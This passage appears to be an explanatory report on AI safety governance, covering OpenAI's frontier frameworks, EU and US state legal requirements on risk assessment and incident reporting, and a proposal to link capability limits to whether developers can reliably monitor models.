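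The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public deployment. In November, OpenAI announced that its new processes included safety cases and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company sets these rules itself and can revise them.

Measure 3.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that means, so the wording does not settle whether a developer may use an AI forecaster, or what record the forecaster would need. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the systemic risks in the EU's AI Act and the catastrophic risks in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) presented it in May as an explanation of how the company's practices fit the new legal requirements.

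According to Jackson and colleagues, the California law requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. Outsiders could check published forecasts more easily if developers gave probabilities and precise questions. New York's RAISE Act will also require reports of critical safety incidents, which could help fill the gap in near-miss records.

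According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, which may lead to common standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a further proposal from 30 November, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can measure perplexity without waiting for an accident, but someone would still have to forecast the perplexity level at which monitoring stops being reliable.
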